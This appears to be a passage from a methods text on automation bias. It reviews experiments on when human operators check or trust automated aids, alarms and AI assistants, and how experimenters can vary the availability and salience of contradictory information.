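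A rough calculation shows that the time it takes to check could matter. Suppose the two readings for a simple fault take nine seconds to check and reveal 90% of wrong diagnoses, and an operator who accepts a wrong diagnosis loses 60 seconds on a useless repair. If *p* is the probability that the aid is wrong, checking saves time on average only when *p* × 0.9 × 60 is greater than 9, so the aid has to be wrong more than once in six diagnoses. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, participants who had seen no early failure received their wrong diagnosis after five or twenty correct ones, a rate of one in six or one in 21. Someone who cared only about finishing quickly would have had no reason to check in either group.

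The participants had more to care about than speed. While the wrong repair ran, the fault continued and they had to control the subsystem by hand. The best reply to the objection is that the experimenters had told them to check, and they knew how to do it and needed only a few readings, which took seconds. That makes it hard to argue that checking was not worth the effort. In many workplaces, operators aren't free to decide whether checking is worth the effort, because the employer or the public would bear the loss.

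The reply establishes that people fell short of a duty. Whether they also chose badly depends on costs that nobody set or measured. If complacency means checking less than a stated standard requires, the AutoCAMS results show it, but they leave open whether the people who skipped readings were inattentive or had decided that the readings were not worth opening.

Opening a reading without taking it in is harder to defend as a strategy than skipping it. The operators who opened everything and still could not report the nitrogen flow spent clicks and time on the check and got nothing from it. They might have saved some mental effort by reading superficially, but once a gauge is open, taking in its value must require little extra effort. If attention did fail in those cases, they are better evidence than any unopened reading that the operators were not following a rational strategy.

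An experimenter can avoid most of this dispute by telling participants how often the aid is wrong, awarding points for correct decisions, and deducting a known number of points for each check. The best strategy then follows from the rule, and participants can check too often as well as too rarely. The experimenter still has to estimate *q* from how often people catch an error once they have checked, so some uncertainty remains.

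### Predicting where people look: SEEV

The checking rule describes what operators should do. To predict what they will do, researchers often use SEEV, a model of visual attention that Christopher Wickens and colleagues developed. It is named after its four terms: salience, effort, expectancy and value. Effort here is only how far the eyes or head must move to reach an area of the display. Expectancy is how often the person expects something to happen there, and value is how much it matters to notice. In its common additive form, the model is

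P(A) = *s*·S − *ef*·EF + *ex*·EX + *v*·V

where P(A) stands for the chance of looking at area A, the capitals are the area's ratings on the four terms, and the small letters are weights. The result is really a score, which the researcher turns into a share of looking by dividing it by the total for all areas.

Suppose an operator has to divide attention between a tracking task, the aid's message and a gauge that contradicts the message. The ratings below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 3, and every weight is 1.

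| Area | S | EF | EX | V | Score | Share of looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking task | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 47% |
| Aid's message | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| Gauge | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 13% |

A flashing border that raised the gauge's salience from 1 to 3 would increase its share of the operator's looks to 4/17, or 24%. Moving the gauge next to the message, which would lower its effort from 2 to 1, would increase the share to 3/16, or 19%, as would raising its value from 2 to 3. Ratings like these are too crude for the exact percentages to mean much, but an experimenter can use the model to predict which of several displays will draw the most looks to the gauge.

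The model already includes two of the three variables in the 2010 proposal, since salience is one of its terms and effort, another term, is part of access cost. It has no term for availability because it scores only areas that are on display. An experimenter has to hold expectancy and value constant while varying availability, salience and access cost. If people in one condition encounter more failures of the aid, or have more to lose from a failure, they will look at the gauge more often for reasons unrelated to the display.

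Comparing SEEV with the checking rule also shows where people are likely to depart from the rule. Expectancy resembles *p*, value resembles *L*, and effort resembles *C*, but salience has no counterpart. A flashing border makes a check more worthwhile only if it makes the reading easier to take in or carries information of its own, whereas in SEEV it attracts looks regardless. Because SEEV adds its terms together, a salient area can attract looks even if it has no value, while under the rule no check is worthwhile when the loss is zero.

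Because the model predicts only where people look, it bears on incomplete checking far more directly than on looking without seeing or discounting.

The dial experiments offer some support for it. Eisma and colleagues varied effort by rearranging the same six bandwidths. With the fast dials in the middle of the screen, looks increased with bandwidth at a slope of 1.00. With the fastest dial in one corner and slow ones in the middle, the slope was 0.44, and students looked at the slowest dial nearly twice as often as before. The slope did not fall steadily across the seven arrangements, though, as the second most effortful had a slope of 0.66. People also tend to look at the middle of a screen anyway, which could account for part of the effect.

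The evidence that expectancy guides looking is weaker than Senders's linear result suggests, because a dial that changes often also moves visibly at the edge of vision. Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023) repeated the task and, in some trials, hid everything outside a window that followed the eyes (*Supplementary data for the article Expectancy or Salience?*). Without peripheral vision, people no longer divided their looks effectively among the dials. The researchers conclude that salience, rather than learned expectation, mainly drives looking in this task. The 2018 data had already suggested this, since students looked more at the faster dials within the first 15 seconds of a video, before they could have learned much about them.

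### How the aid's reliability changes checking

To separate expectancy from salience, an experimenter can keep the gauges the same and vary how often the operator needs to catch a problem on them. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2012) did this in *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, tracking the eye movements of 65 engineering students. The students kept a cursor on a target, managed fuel tanks and watched four engine gauges, which malfunctioned 16 times in each ten-minute block. For four of the five groups, a red light came on for most of the malfunctions, and the student then had to find the affected gauge. The alarm missed one, two, four or five of the 16, depending on the group, so it was 93.75%, 87.5%, 75% or 68.75% reliable. The fifth group had no alarm.

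Over all three blocks, the two groups with the most reliable alarms spent a small, stable share of their time looking at the gauges. The group with the least reliable alarm spent an increasing share, as did the group with no alarm. The number of fixations on the gauges did not depend on reliability, so people with a more reliable alarm may have looked about as often but for less time.

People adjusted even though they were not perfectly informed. Those with the two best alarms underestimated them, estimating the 93.75% alarm at about 87%. Skitka's students had similarly underrated their aid.

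Looking less appeared to make students miss more malfunctions. Students with the least reliable alarm caught 75% of the malfunctions it missed, while those with the most reliable alarm caught only 51%. The difference was not statistically significant, but the test was weak because the 13 students with the most reliable alarm each faced only three such malfunctions in the whole session. The 51% is therefore 20 malfunctions out of 39.

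Moray warned against reading figures like these as complacency. In an average block, the alarm and the student both missed 1.26 malfunctions at the lowest reliability (the alarm missed five, and the student failed to catch a quarter of them) and 0.49 at the highest. The students who watched least carefully for malfunctions the alarm had missed therefore overlooked fewer of them, because their more reliable alarm missed so few.

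Still, it's not clear that they put the attention they saved to good use. They spent more time looking at the tracking task, but by the last block they tracked no better than anyone else. If the extra looks at the cursor gained them nothing, they could have watched the gauges more closely with little loss to their tracking, and by the checking rule they should have. Only an experiment that assigns a value to performance on each task could settle this.

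Operators' behaviour follows how reliable they think an aid is more closely than how much they say they trust it. Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, gave 56 people a simulated chemical plant whose alarms they could not check against other information. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true. The more reliable people thought the alarms were, the more often they responded (a correlation of .65), and their trust ratings did not explain the link. Trust was lowest for the 50% alarm, which was the least predictable, and higher for the 10% alarm. To find out whether two groups have the same expectancy, researchers should therefore ask them how often they think the aid is wrong, not only how much they trust it.

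Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that people rationally chose the most efficient strategy. This fits the 70% and 90% alarms, to which people responded more than nine times in ten, but it fits the 30% alarm less well. A right decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so the best policy for the 30% alarm was to ignore it every time, for an average gain of 0.8 points per alarm. People instead responded about as often as they thought the alarm was true. Responding to 30% of alarms at random gains an average of only 0.32 points per alarm, and every response also took time from the other task.

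### How accountability and incentives change checking

Researchers can raise the value of being right by making people accountable, so that they expect to have to justify what they did. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report that students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not. In the checking rule, accountability shifts some of the loss from a wrong decision to the person who decides whether to check.

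The effect may not carry over to professionals. In the 1998 flight simulator experiment, Mosier and colleagues also tried to make some of their pilots feel accountable. This made no reliable difference, perhaps because professional pilots already feel so accountable that an experimenter can add nothing. Pilots who said afterwards that they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, in which case making a careless pilot accountable would achieve little.

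Money has a similar effect to accountability, at least on how much people use advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, choosing questions that the AI system would almost always get wrong. Some participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, but could avoid the risk by declining to answer.

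In the second study, which had 812 participants, people who could ask the AI did so on average for 5.44 of the six questions without pay and 4.93 with pay. Their accuracy was 10% without pay and 17% with it. The paid participants still hardly ever declined to answer, and they lost about six cents a question under the scoring rule, when declining would have cost them nothing. The incentive helped, but they remained far from the best strategy, perhaps because they didn't know how bad the advice was. Participants with access to the AI were much more confident than those without it.

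People can ask for advice less often without checking it more. Participants could check the AI's answer only against their own memory of the film, and the experiment did not measure whether they did. The last study is closer to an operator using an aid, because the advice appeared automatically. Pay still raised accuracy from 7% to 14%, and fewer requests cannot explain the increase because participants did not request advice. They must have rejected more of the advice they were shown, either because they thought harder about what they remembered or because they gave their memory more weight relative to the AI's answer.

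## Varying whether contradictory information is available

In the film experiment, people could check the AI's answer only against their own memory of a scene. Someone who had never noticed the colour of a uniform had no contradictory information to neglect. To study attention, an experimenter has to control how much contradictory information each person can get, and know whether it is enough to show that the aid's answer is wrong.

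### Four levels of availability

The table uses the blocked nitrogen valve from AutoCAMS, where the aid wrongly diagnoses a fault that would leave the nitrogen flow unchanged.

| Level | What the operator can consult | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only the aid's advice | The flow and tank displays are blank |
| Partial | Some evidence, but too little to settle the matter | The tank level is readable and the flow display is blank |
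| Complete on request | All the evidence, after some action | Both readings open when the operator clicks on them |
| Complete and always shown | All the evidence, with no action needed | Both readings stay on the screen |

The last two levels offer the same information but differ in access cost, and perhaps in salience. Comparing blank displays with clickable ones doesn't isolate the effect of availability either, because opening readings takes time away from other tasks. One remedy is to give the "none" group a clickable panel too, showing readings that look the same whether the aid is right or wrong, such as cabin temperature. Both groups then have the same opportunity to click, although the "none" group will probably soon stop using the panel.

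Participants should also know which level they are on. If the readings are sometimes blank without warning, participants may learn that clicking often reveals nothing and stop clicking even when the readings are there. An experimenter can prevent this by keeping each participant at one level or announcing the level before each fault.

### Why "none" is only a baseline

People at the "none" level have nothing to neglect, so their errors serve only as a baseline. That baseline replaces an assumption in the earlier algebra, which was that everyone who has not taken in the contradiction follows the aid. In reality some people reject advice without any evidence against it. Let *f* be the probability of following wrong advice without having taken in a contradiction. The rate of commission errors is then

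E = (1 − a)·f + a·d

where *a* is again the probability of taking in the contradiction, and *d* the probability of following the aid after taking it in. At the "none" level *a* is zero, so the error rate is *f*.

Suppose 90% of people follow the wrong advice with no information, and 42% do so when complete information is available on request. Suppose also that clicks and recall questions indicate that 60% took in the contradiction. If the other 40% still follow the advice at the 90% rate, they account for 0.4 × 0.9, or 36 of the 42 percentage points. The remaining 6 points come from people who took in the contradiction but discounted it. They are 10% of the 60% who took it in, so *d* is 10%.

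The estimate depends on the assumption that people who skip a check behave like people who could not make one. Those who skip it may well trust the aid more. If all of them followed the aid, discounting would account for only 2 points and *d* would be about 3%.

### Why partial information is hard to interpret

An operator who reads all the available information and still follows wrong advice seems to have either missed the evidence against it or discounted that evidence. But if the available information is incomplete, the operator may have read it correctly and drawn the conclusion it supported.

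Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time, and a separate sensor disagrees with it in 80% of the cases where the aid is wrong and 20% of the cases where the aid is right. In 1,000 cases, the sensor disagrees in 80 of the 100 where the aid is wrong and in 180 of the 900 where it is right. When they disagree, the chance that the aid is wrong is therefore 80/260, or 31%, so an operator is still more likely to be right by following the aid.

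If the experimenter records every such case as a commission error, a perfectly attentive operator will have a high error rate. With this aid, a disagreement justifies rejecting the advice only if it is more than nine times as likely when the aid is wrong as when it is right, and the sensor's disagreement is only four times as likely. If a second, independent sensor of the same quality also disagreed, rejecting the advice would be justified, because the combined ratio would be 16 and the chance that the aid is wrong would rise to 64%.

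This calculation is worth doing for every level before the experiment starts. If the evidence at a given level justifies following the aid, the experimenter cannot treat a participant's final choice to follow it as a sign of inattention. The experimenter can still ask participants what they read and how likely they think the aid is to be wrong.

### Alarms that people could or could not check

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, studied the effect of availability with a simulated chemical plant. Participants calculated and ordered supplies of chemicals while about six containers of finished product a minute passed a quality-control station. An alarm system showed a red light if it classified a container as faulty and a green light if it classified it as sound. Participants had five seconds to send the container for reworking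 or let it pass. A right decision earned two points, a wrong one lost two, and each correct order for chemicals earned 1.5.

The experimenters varied how many containers were faulty, while the alarm system always flagged 80% of faulty containers and 40% of sound ones. With about five faulty containers in 100, the system flags four of them and about 38 sound ones, so only about 10% of its alarms are true. Between 10% and 90% of alarms were true, depending on the group, as in Wiczorek and Manzey's 2010 experiment. All participants practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer for wrong decisions, and then saw the system's actual figures.

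The first experiment, in which 56 students could not check an alarm, appears to be that same experiment. On average, people again seemed to match their response rate to the share of true alarms, and by the second block the group whose alarms were true 10% of the time responded to only about 16% of them. But individuals behaved very differently. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored at least 90% of alarms, three responded to nearly every one, and 16 responded to some and ignored others.

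Ignoring alarms after many false ones is called the cry-wolf effect. Ignoring them was the best policy under this scoring rule when most alarms were false, as with the 30% alarm earlier, but a missed fault in a real plant could be far more serious than a false alarm.

In the second experiment, 80 other students could check any container before deciding. To check one, they clicked a button, picked the container from a list, waited two seconds and saw an image of its heat distribution, which always revealed whether it was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not order chemicals.

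The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Of the 32 people whose alarms were true only 10% or 30% of the time, two ignored more than half of them and none ignored 90%. Most people checked the alarms instead. The 10% group did best, making the right decision on 98% of alarms, because they checked nearly all of them. The 70% group was right on 82% and the 90% group on 87%.

### What the alarm experiments say about automation bias

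Ignoring a true alarm means relying on the aid too little, which is the opposite of automation bias. The main result of the second experiment is therefore not evidence that availability reduces commission errors. To test that, we need to know how often people acted on false alarms.

In the 90% group, the most common response to an alarm was to follow it without checking. Five of the 16 people did so almost every time in the second block, and the others did so for between 23% and 82% of alarms. True and false alarms looked identical until someone checked them, so these figures are also rough estimates of how often each person followed a false alarm. Without the option to check, people in this group had followed nearly every alarm. Making contradictory information available thus seems to have reduced the errors while leaving many in place, and to have helped least where the aid was most reliable.

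By the checking rule, the people who skipped the check were probably right to do so, so they may not have been inattentive. A correct decision was worth four points more than a wrong one, and a check removed all doubt. In the first experiment, people with the less valid alarms sent an order about every ten seconds, so an eight-second check lost them roughly three-quarters of an order, or a little over one point.

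| Alarms that are true | Best response without checking | Value of a check (points) | Most common response when checks were possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ignore | 0.4 | Check |
| 30% | Ignore | 1.2 | Check |
| 50% | Either | 2.0 | Check |
| 70% | Respond | 1.2 | Check |
| 90% | Respond | 0.4 | Respond without checking |

Checking had the same small benefit in the 10% and 90% groups, yet the 10% group checked and the 90% group mostly did not. Manzey and colleagues had expected both groups to check little. They suggest that people find it worse to err by ignoring an aid than by following it, even when the penalties are equal. If so, operators will check more readily before rejecting advice than before accepting it, and so will tend to miss the errors that matter for automation bias.

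People were quicker to doubt the green lights. When 98% of green lights were correct, people checked almost none of them, but when 93% were correct, they checked about 40%. Missing a faulty container behind a green light would be an omission error, so experimenters should not assume that availability affects omission and commission errors equally.

The experiments can't separate the routes to a commission error. The image was so clear that Manzey and colleagues count every check as leading to the right decision, which leaves incomplete checking as the only possible route. The comparison between the two experiments is also weaker than one within a single experiment would be, because the experimenters did not randomly assign people to have or lack the check, and the maximum bonus rose from €8 to €15. These differences are unlikely to explain such a large change in behaviour, but they could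 have affected its size.

Other research supports the general pattern. According to Manzey and colleagues, James Bliss's 2003 review of his own studies found that at most 12% of people treated all alarms alike when they could check them, compared with up to 52% when they could not. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, found that as the share of true alarms rose, people followed alarms unchecked more often (a slope of 0.74) and checked them less often (a slope of −0.52). The relationship with checking may not be linear, since in the second alarm experiment checking stayed about level when 10% to 70% of alarms were true and fell only at 90%.

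Schuler also ran an experiment with 25 people in each of five conditions. Participants tracked a target and searched images for threats with an imperfect aid. With practice, their behaviour moved towards a theoretical best strategy that accounted for their ability to check. This strategy still needs testing, but the result is another reason to calculate what a sensible person would do before calling unchecked compliance a bias.

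### Evidence about the world and information about the aid

As in the Patriot case, only evidence about the world, such as a fuel gauge reading, can be contradictory information. A notice that the aid is right 75% of the time, or a message that it is 60% confident in its present advice, is information about the aid. Such information changes *p*, the chance that the aid's advice is wrong, and so affects whether a check is worthwhile.

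Information about individual alarms and information about the alarm system's overall reliability can have opposite effects on how often people respond. Bliss, Jeans and Prioux (1996), in *Dual-Task Performance as a Function of Individual Alarm Validity*, had 100 students respond to alarms while doing a tracking task. People who received information about each alarm's validity as it occurred responded less often but more appropriately. People who had learned beforehand how reliable the system was responded more often. An experimenter who combined both groups under "more information" could have found no effect.

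Confidence messages fall between these cases because they concern the aid but change with each piece of advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which an aid advised pilots about ice on their aircraft. Some pilots saw a continually updated graph of the aid's confidence, while others knew only its overall reliability. The pilots with the graph were less prone to automation bias, but a common strategy was to reject all low-confidence advice, even when it was correct.

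Tatasciore and colleagues found no such benefit in their experiment. For each mission, 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles by comparing travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could discover them, adjusting for conditions such as rain. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. For about half the students, it also stated whether it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and these students knew that it was right 90% of the time when "highly" confident and 60% when "somewhat" confident.

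Every student did 100 missions with low transparency and 100 with high transparency. With high transparency, graphs showed how the aid had calculated its scores and which conditions it had taken into account. At both levels of transparency, all the contradictory information was always on display, because the map and a list of alerts showed everything that affected the vehicles. Students could compare the graphs with the alerts to find what the aid had missed.

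| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence messages, low transparency | 85% | 28% |
| No confidence messages, high transparency | 91% | 27% |
| Confidence messages, low transparency | 87% | 28% |
| Confidence messages, high transparency | 91% | 27% |

Transparency improved accuracy, but only because students accepted more of the correct advice. It had no detectable effect on commission errors. Students also decided about a second faster with high transparency, so the graphs may have made the advice look convincing without prompting them to test it.

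The confidence messages had no overall effect, although students clearly used them. They followed 26% of the wrong advice when the aid was somewhat confident and 36% when it was highly confident. The trust produced by high confidence offset the caution produced by low confidence. The 36% figure is rather uncertain because each student saw only five highly confident wrong recommendations in each block of 100.

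### Do concurrent tasks explain the difference?

Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that confidence information may help mainly when people have other work to do. The students in their study had only one task. In two earlier studies, participants had a second task without automation, and alarms with graded warnings, such as "potentially too high" and "too high", worked better than simple on-off alarms. Someone with too little time to check everything can use a confidence message to decide what to check, or rely on it instead of checking.

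Some of the evidence fits this. Bartlett and McCarley found no benefit from graded confidence when people only had to judge whether an image contained more blue or orange dots. In the last of the 2014 alarm experiments, an extra task made people check less and depend more on how valid the alarms usually were. The students with the uninhabited vehicles were not short of time, as they took about 11 of the 25 seconds allowed.

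But Tatasciore and colleagues also mention a simpler explanation for the pilots' result. In McGuirl and Sarter's experiment, low-confidence advice was correct only 25% of the time, so a pilot could avoid most errors by rejecting it without checking any other evidence about the ice. In the newer experiment, low-confidence advice was correct 60% of the time, so a student who knew nothing else should have accepted it. The low-confidence message could help only by prompting students to look more closely at the map and alerts.

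The pilots' lower rate of automation bias is therefore weak evidence that they verified more. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could vary both the presence of a second task and the accuracy of low-confidence advice. If the second task explains the benefit, the messages should help people who have one even when low-confidence advice is right 60% of the time. If the accuracy of the advice explains it, the messages should help even people with a single task when that advice is right 25% of the time. Recording what people look at would show whether they used the messages to direct their checking or to avoid checking.

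People may also misunderstand what a system's confidence means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users of AI chatbots for *When Should I Trust This?* One took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified its answer, so she didn't need to. In their experiment with 5,151 people, labels for confidence and sources had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy an answer seemed, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The experiment measured opinions about answers, so it doesn't show whether a confidence label makes people check less.

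### Do people open the sources that AI assistants offer?

Most AI assistants that search the web offer links with their answers. If the linked sources contain enough to refute a wrong answer, they are at the "complete on request" level. Few studies of these assistants record what people do with the links. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) lists 18 studies of people using AI advice. All of them examine reliance, but only six examine verification.

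Researchers who have recorded clicks on references have found few. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Engagement was highest with ChatGPT, with rates of about 22% for hovering over references and 12% for clicking on them. It is unclear whether these rates are per reference or per answer. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so if the rates are per reference, the students clicked about once per answer, which might be enough to check a simple fact. If the rates are per answer, the students clicked on no references for most answers. The study is too small to estimate how often people in general open sources.

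The rate also seems low in ordinary browsing. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that users very rarely clicked on the sources cited in Google's AI-generated summaries. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. Google may produce summaries mostly for questions that need only a short answer, which could explain some of the gap.

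Counting clicks on the offered links can also miss a lot of checking. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. For all six questions, 82 people consulted pages that did not come from an AI system, while 63 never did. Only 1% of the visits to these non-AI pages were to pages the chatbot had linked to.

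Visiting more of these pages did not predict more correct answers, even when the chatbot was wrong. One reason may be that the contradictory information was only partly available. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which web sources conflict, and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so even a careful searcher could easily find a page that repeated the error. The browser extension recorded which pages people opened but not what they read there, so it is unclear whether the pages misled people or people read them carelessly.

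Access to good evidence seems to help people judge AI output. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people with access to evidence could judge an AI system's fact-checks successfully, regardless of the explanation that came with them. But their task was to check facts, which itself encourages people to look at the evidence. People can also check a source and still give the wrong answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who checked a source when ChatGPT was wrong gave the correct answer seven times and ChatGPT's answer four times.

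### Checking that the manipulation worked

The experimenter first needs to know that the "complete" level is complete. The simplest test is to give the same information to people who have no aid. In AutoCAMS, nearly all such people found the right diagnosis, so the readings were sufficient. The result was less clear in the vehicle task, where students chose the wrong vehicle about 17% of the time in practice missions without the aid. They later followed 27% of the aid's wrong advice, but many of those errors may have come from the difficulty of the task rather than the influence of the aid.

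The "none" level needs the opposite test, in which pilot participants who earn a bonus for spotting wrong advice should do no better than chance. If they do better, some cue is revealing the errors, such as a slight delay before wrong advice or an implausible diagnosis. At the partial level, their success rate should match the rate the experimenter calculated from the evidence. On-request information must also be available when people ask for it. Yazan and colleagues kept generating chatbot answers until all the links worked, because a broken link would have made the information unavailable.

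People must also have seen the advice. Yazan and colleagues kept each question on the screen for at least ten seconds and then asked which answer the chatbot had chosen. Someone who misidentifies the chatbot's answer cannot have been following it deliberately, even if their own answer matches.

After the last trial, the experimenter should ask participants whether and how they could check the advice, and how often they think the aid was wrong. The last question matters because people who can check will discover more of the aid's errors, so the availability conditions may also come to differ in how reliable participants expect the aid to be. Manzey and colleagues dealt with this by giving everyone feedback during practice and then telling them the actual error rates before the main trials.

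The experimenter should not exclude people for failing to open or notice the contradictory information, since that is one of the outcomes under study. Excluding people for low effort can also remove those who show this outcome. Yazan and colleagues removed people who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes. Some of them were probably rushing to get paid, but a person who trusts a chatbot completely and never checks it would behave the same way. It is safer to base exclusions on behaviour unrelated to the aid, such as performance on a separate task, and the experimenter should set the rule before seeing the data.

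## Varying how noticeable contradictory information is

Operators can miss contradictory information even when it is complete and on display. In the life-support simulator, some operators opened the nitrogen flow reading but could not report it afterwards. To test whether a more noticeable reading would have helped them, an experimenter has to change how strongly the reading attracts attention without changing what it shows or how hard it is to read.

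### Changing the display but not the content

Suppose the nitrogen flow reading is always on the screen. The table lists six ways to make it more noticeable, each of which can also change something else.

| Means | More noticeable version | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Position | In the centre of the screen instead of a corner | The glance is shorter, which lowers the access cost |
| Size | Digits twice as tall | The value is easier to read |
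| Contrast | Black digits instead of pale grey | The pale version may be illegible, which makes it unavailable |
| Motion | A frame that pulses around the reading | The pulsing may disrupt other tasks |
| Sound | A click whenever the value changes | Operators learn of a change without looking |
| Nearness to the advice | Beside the aid's message | The two are easier to compare |

The pulsing frame is probably the cleanest option, because the digits keep their size and place.

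A border that flashes only when a gauge contradicts the aid, like the one imagined earlier for Skitka's screen, lets an operator tell that the aid is wrong without reading the gauge. To change only salience, the experimenter has to make the border flash just as often when the aid is right.

A border around whichever gauge is relevant to the current diagnosis shows operators where to look. The experimenter can avoid this by giving each participant one prominent gauge for the whole session. Half the participants see a pulsing frame around the nitrogen flow and half see it around the oxygen flow, but everyone receives a wrong diagnosis that only the nitrogen flow contradicts. The frame then gives no hint about which gauge matters, and both groups have equally busy screens. If the nitrogen group makes fewer commission errors, the likely reason is that the contradictory reading was more noticeable.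 People may get used to a frame that pulses for an hour, so the experimenter should also check its effect late in the session.

### Timing detection without the aid

An experimenter who claims that one display is more noticeable than another needs evidence other than the error rates that the difference is supposed to explain. The simplest evidence comes from a separate test in which people do the same tracking task on the same screen without an aid, and press a key whenever they see the nitrogen flow leave its normal range. The experimenter records how long they take and how many changes they miss. The changes should come at irregular intervals, with long stretches without any, so that the experimenter can detect false presses.

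The experimenter should also check that the displays are equally easy to read by telling people exactly where to look and timing how long they take to read the value aloud. The figures below are invented.

| Display | Time to notice a change | Changes missed | Time to read the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale digits in a corner | 4.0 s | 30% | 0.8 s |
| The same digits with a pulsing frame | 1.5 s | 5% | 0.8 s |
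| Large digits in the centre | 1.5 s | 5% | 0.5 s |

The first two displays differ in how soon people notice a change but not in how long they take to read it, so comparing them tests salience. The third is as noticeable as the second but quicker to read. If it reduced commission errors, the shorter reading time might be the reason.

These times can rank displays, but they don't predict how operators will behave, because people waiting for the flow to change will notice the change sooner than operators who trust the aid and expect nothing to happen. To approximate the operators' situation more closely, the experimenter can change the flow once before explaining the test, then ask people whether they noticed anything.

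The test needs adapting if the contradictory information does not change. The contradictory needle on Skitka's screen often did not move, so there was no change to detect. An experimenter could instead show the screen for half a second and ask where that needle was pointing.

Errors in written answers are harder to time, but researchers can run a pilot study to count how many people find them. In a pilot for *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to evaluate three answers from an AI assistant. One answer broke a requirement the user had stated, and another contradicted its source. Six people identified the broken requirement, but only one identified the factual error. The researchers therefore used only broken requirements in the main experiment, because so few people found the factual error that a drop in detection would have been hard to measure.

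In this pilot, people could find the broken requirement by comparing the answer with a short brief, but they had to consult the source to find the factual error, which took more effort. The pilot therefore doesn't establish that the broken requirement was more salient than the factual error.

### Prominent advice and highlights

An experimenter also has to control the salience of the aid's advice. A pulsing frame that stands out beside a line of plain text may go unnoticed beside a flashing red message. SEEV, the model of where people look, divides looks among the areas of a screen, so a more prominent message reduces the gauge's share. With the invented ratings used earlier, cutting the salience of the aid's message from 3 to 1 would raise the gauge's share of looks only from 13% to 15%, a much smaller increase than the flashing border would produce.

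Making the advice fainter can also reduce commission errors simply because fewer people read it, so asking participants what the aid advised is especially important here.

A highlight that appears mainly when the advice is wrong is useful, but people may come to rely on it as a second aid. For example, if an aid gives 1,000 diagnoses and 100 are wrong, a highlight might mark the contradictory gauge for 80 of the wrong diagnoses and a gauge for 90 of the 900 correct ones.

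| | Diagnoses | Wrong diagnoses | Chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a highlight | 170 | 80 | 47% |
| Without a highlight | 830 | 20 | 2.4% |

Suppose an operator checks half of all diagnoses at random, and the checks reveal 90% of the errors in the diagnoses checked. Without the highlight, the operator makes 500 checks and catches 45 of the 100 wrong diagnoses. If the operator instead checks all the highlighted diagnoses and only those, 170 checks catch 72. However, the operator then misses all 20 wrong diagnoses that aren't highlighted, whereas random checks would catch nine of them.

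An experiment in which the highlight always marks the error would measure the benefit of highlighting but not this drawback. The experimenter should include some wrong advice without a highlight and some correct advice with one, and report the error rates separately. People who have only seen the highlight work reliably will also experience its first failure, just as they experience the aid's first failure.

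### Moving the display to where people are looking

In the 1990s, researchers tested whether people would monitor an automated task better if its display were easier to see. They started from a flight simulation in which people tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while automation handled malfunctions on a set of gauges, and the participants had to catch any it missed. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* reports experiments from 1993 with this simulation, in which 40 people each completed four 30-minute sessions. They caught far fewer of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

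The gauges in these early studies were at the edge of the screen, away from the manual tasks, so people might have missed failures simply because they were looking elsewhere. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, moved the gauges to the centre. Twelve non-pilots completed four 30-minute sessions over two days. For six, the automation caught 87.5% of malfunctions throughout, and for the other six it alternated between 87.5% and 56.25%. During the last 20 minutes, the experimenters simulated a total failure by switching the automation off but leaving its display in place.

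People whose automation had constant reliability still monitored poorly, while those whose automation had variable reliability did not. Singh and colleagues found no sign that people traded off one task against another, or accuracy against speed. They concluded that putting an automated task in the centre of the screen cannot prevent monitoring failures.

That conclusion is a little too strong. All twelve participants apparently had the gauges in the center of the screen, so the comparison with gauges at the edge relies on earlier studies. Moving the gauges might have helped everyone somewhat while still leaving a gap between the constant-reliability and variable-reliability groups. With six people in each group, the experiment could not have measured a modest improvement precisely.

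Duley and colleagues went further in 1997 by superimposing the automated display on a manual task, so that people looking at the manual task were also looking at the gauges. Participants still monitored the automation poorly.

These results suggest that pointing the eyes at a display is not enough. Let *g* be the chance that an operator looks at the contradictory reading, and *t* the chance that the operator takes it in after looking. If we ignore what people notice from the corner of the eye, the chance of taking in the contradiction, which was *a* in the earlier algebra, is

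*a* = *g* × *t*

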